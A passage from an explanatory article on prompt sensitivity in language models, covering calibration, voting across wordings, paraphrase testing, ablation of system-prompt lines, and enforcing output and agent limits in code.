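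The simplest adjustment divides each answer's probability by its probability for the meaningless input and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that two templates present the same question with the options A and B:

| | Template 1: A | Template 1: B | Template 2: A | Template 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless input | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real question | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
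| After calibration | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Without calibration, the model answers A under template 1 and B under template 2, but after calibration it answers B under both. Other versions of calibration estimate the bias from the average prediction over many real questions, or by changing which letter labels each option. Averaging can overestimate the bias toward A if A is the right answer to most of the questions.

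Calibration can't remove all sensitivity to wording. It corrects a bias a template has on every question, but Sadrieh found that the best template often differs from one question to the next. Calibration also doesn't apply directly to free-form responses like our summary, and developers have to estimate the bias again for each new task or model.

Averaging over templates can reduce the effect of any one wording. This means asking the model the same question in several wordings, then taking the most common answer or averaging the probabilities. If five wordings each produce the right answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But different wordings of a question tend to fail together, so the improvement is smaller.

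In the earlier example with four items and four wordings, a vote would always get item B right, since three wordings succeed, and item C wrong, since only one does. The answers would no longer depend on the wording, but accuracy would remain 50%. Faghih and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA suggest that this happens in practice.

Voting on five wordings takes five times as many model calls. A better-known method, self-consistency, samples several lines of reasoning from one prompt and takes the most common answer. This reduces the effect of chance, but if the wording misleads the model, most of the samples may be wrong in the same way.

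### Testing several wordings

None of these methods removes prompt sensitivity, so developers still need to measure it in their own products. They can test several wordings and report the average success rate, the rate under the worst wording, and the share of items whose result changes with the wording.

Testing every item in every wording takes a lot of work. IFEval++ requires ten times as many responses as IFEval, and someone also has to check the paraphrases. Dong and colleagues found that passing a whole group became steadily harder as they added rephrasings, up to about 16. Larger groups also revealed differences between models. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini were about equally reliable on small groups, but GPT-4.1-mini was more reliable on larger ones.

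A test can also give each item one wording chosen at random. This estimates average success across the wordings with no more responses than an ordinary test, but it can't show which items are sensitive to wording. A developer could use this method for routine tests and run all the wordings on a smaller set of important items.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

An ablation can show whether a line in a system prompt helps, does nothing or causes harm. Anthropic used this method to find the harmful length limit in Claude Code, but only after release. Testing before release costs more than a single run of the evaluation. For a 50-line prompt, three models and 500 test items, removing each line once requires

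(50 + 1) × 3 × 500 = 76,500 responses,

where the extra 1 is the complete prompt. Repeated runs multiply this number. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would flag about 2.5 of 50 harmless lines per model, so a developer should retest any suspicious line on new items.

Testing for lines that interact would take far more tests, since 50 lines form 1,225 pairs. When a developer already knows that a prompt lowers performance, it is faster to remove half the lines, see whether the problem disappears, and keep halving whichever part contains it. This finds one harmful line among 50 in about six rounds, if that line causes the harm by itself and the effect is large enough to measure reliably.

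System prompts should be tested on each model separately because the same prompt can affect models differently. Dong and colleagues ran IFEval++ with six system prompts, including three personas. Some personas lowered the share of groups passed by up to 8.2%. One persona clearly harmed Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3. A system prompt that encouraged models to follow instructions better did not improve their results.

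### Enforcing limits in code

Even a well-tested instruction works only most of the time. When a requirement allows no exceptions and can be expressed exactly in code, software can enforce it without relying on the model. For example, even strong models had trouble writing entirely in capitals in IFEval++, but a single line of code can convert any text to capitals.

For JSON, the software can set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero as the model writes. The reply will then be valid JSON if the model finishes it, but the fields can still contain wrong information. A word limit is harder to enforce well. Cutting our summary off after 50 words may leave half a sentence, so it is better to request another summary and, if that also fails, pass the task to an editor.

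Code can also limit what an agent can do. If the agent in the earlier example has no permission to delete files, it can't delete them however the instruction is worded. But the restriction has to cover every way of getting the same result, since an agent that can overwrite a file with blank text can still destroy its contents.

Such limits take time to write and maintain, and they can block legitimate work. An agent that can't delete anything can't remove a duplicate when the user wants it gone. The software could ask the user to approve each deletion, but that would interrupt them. For a vague requirement like "leave out the gossip", the newspaper would still have to rely on the prompt or have an editor read the summary.
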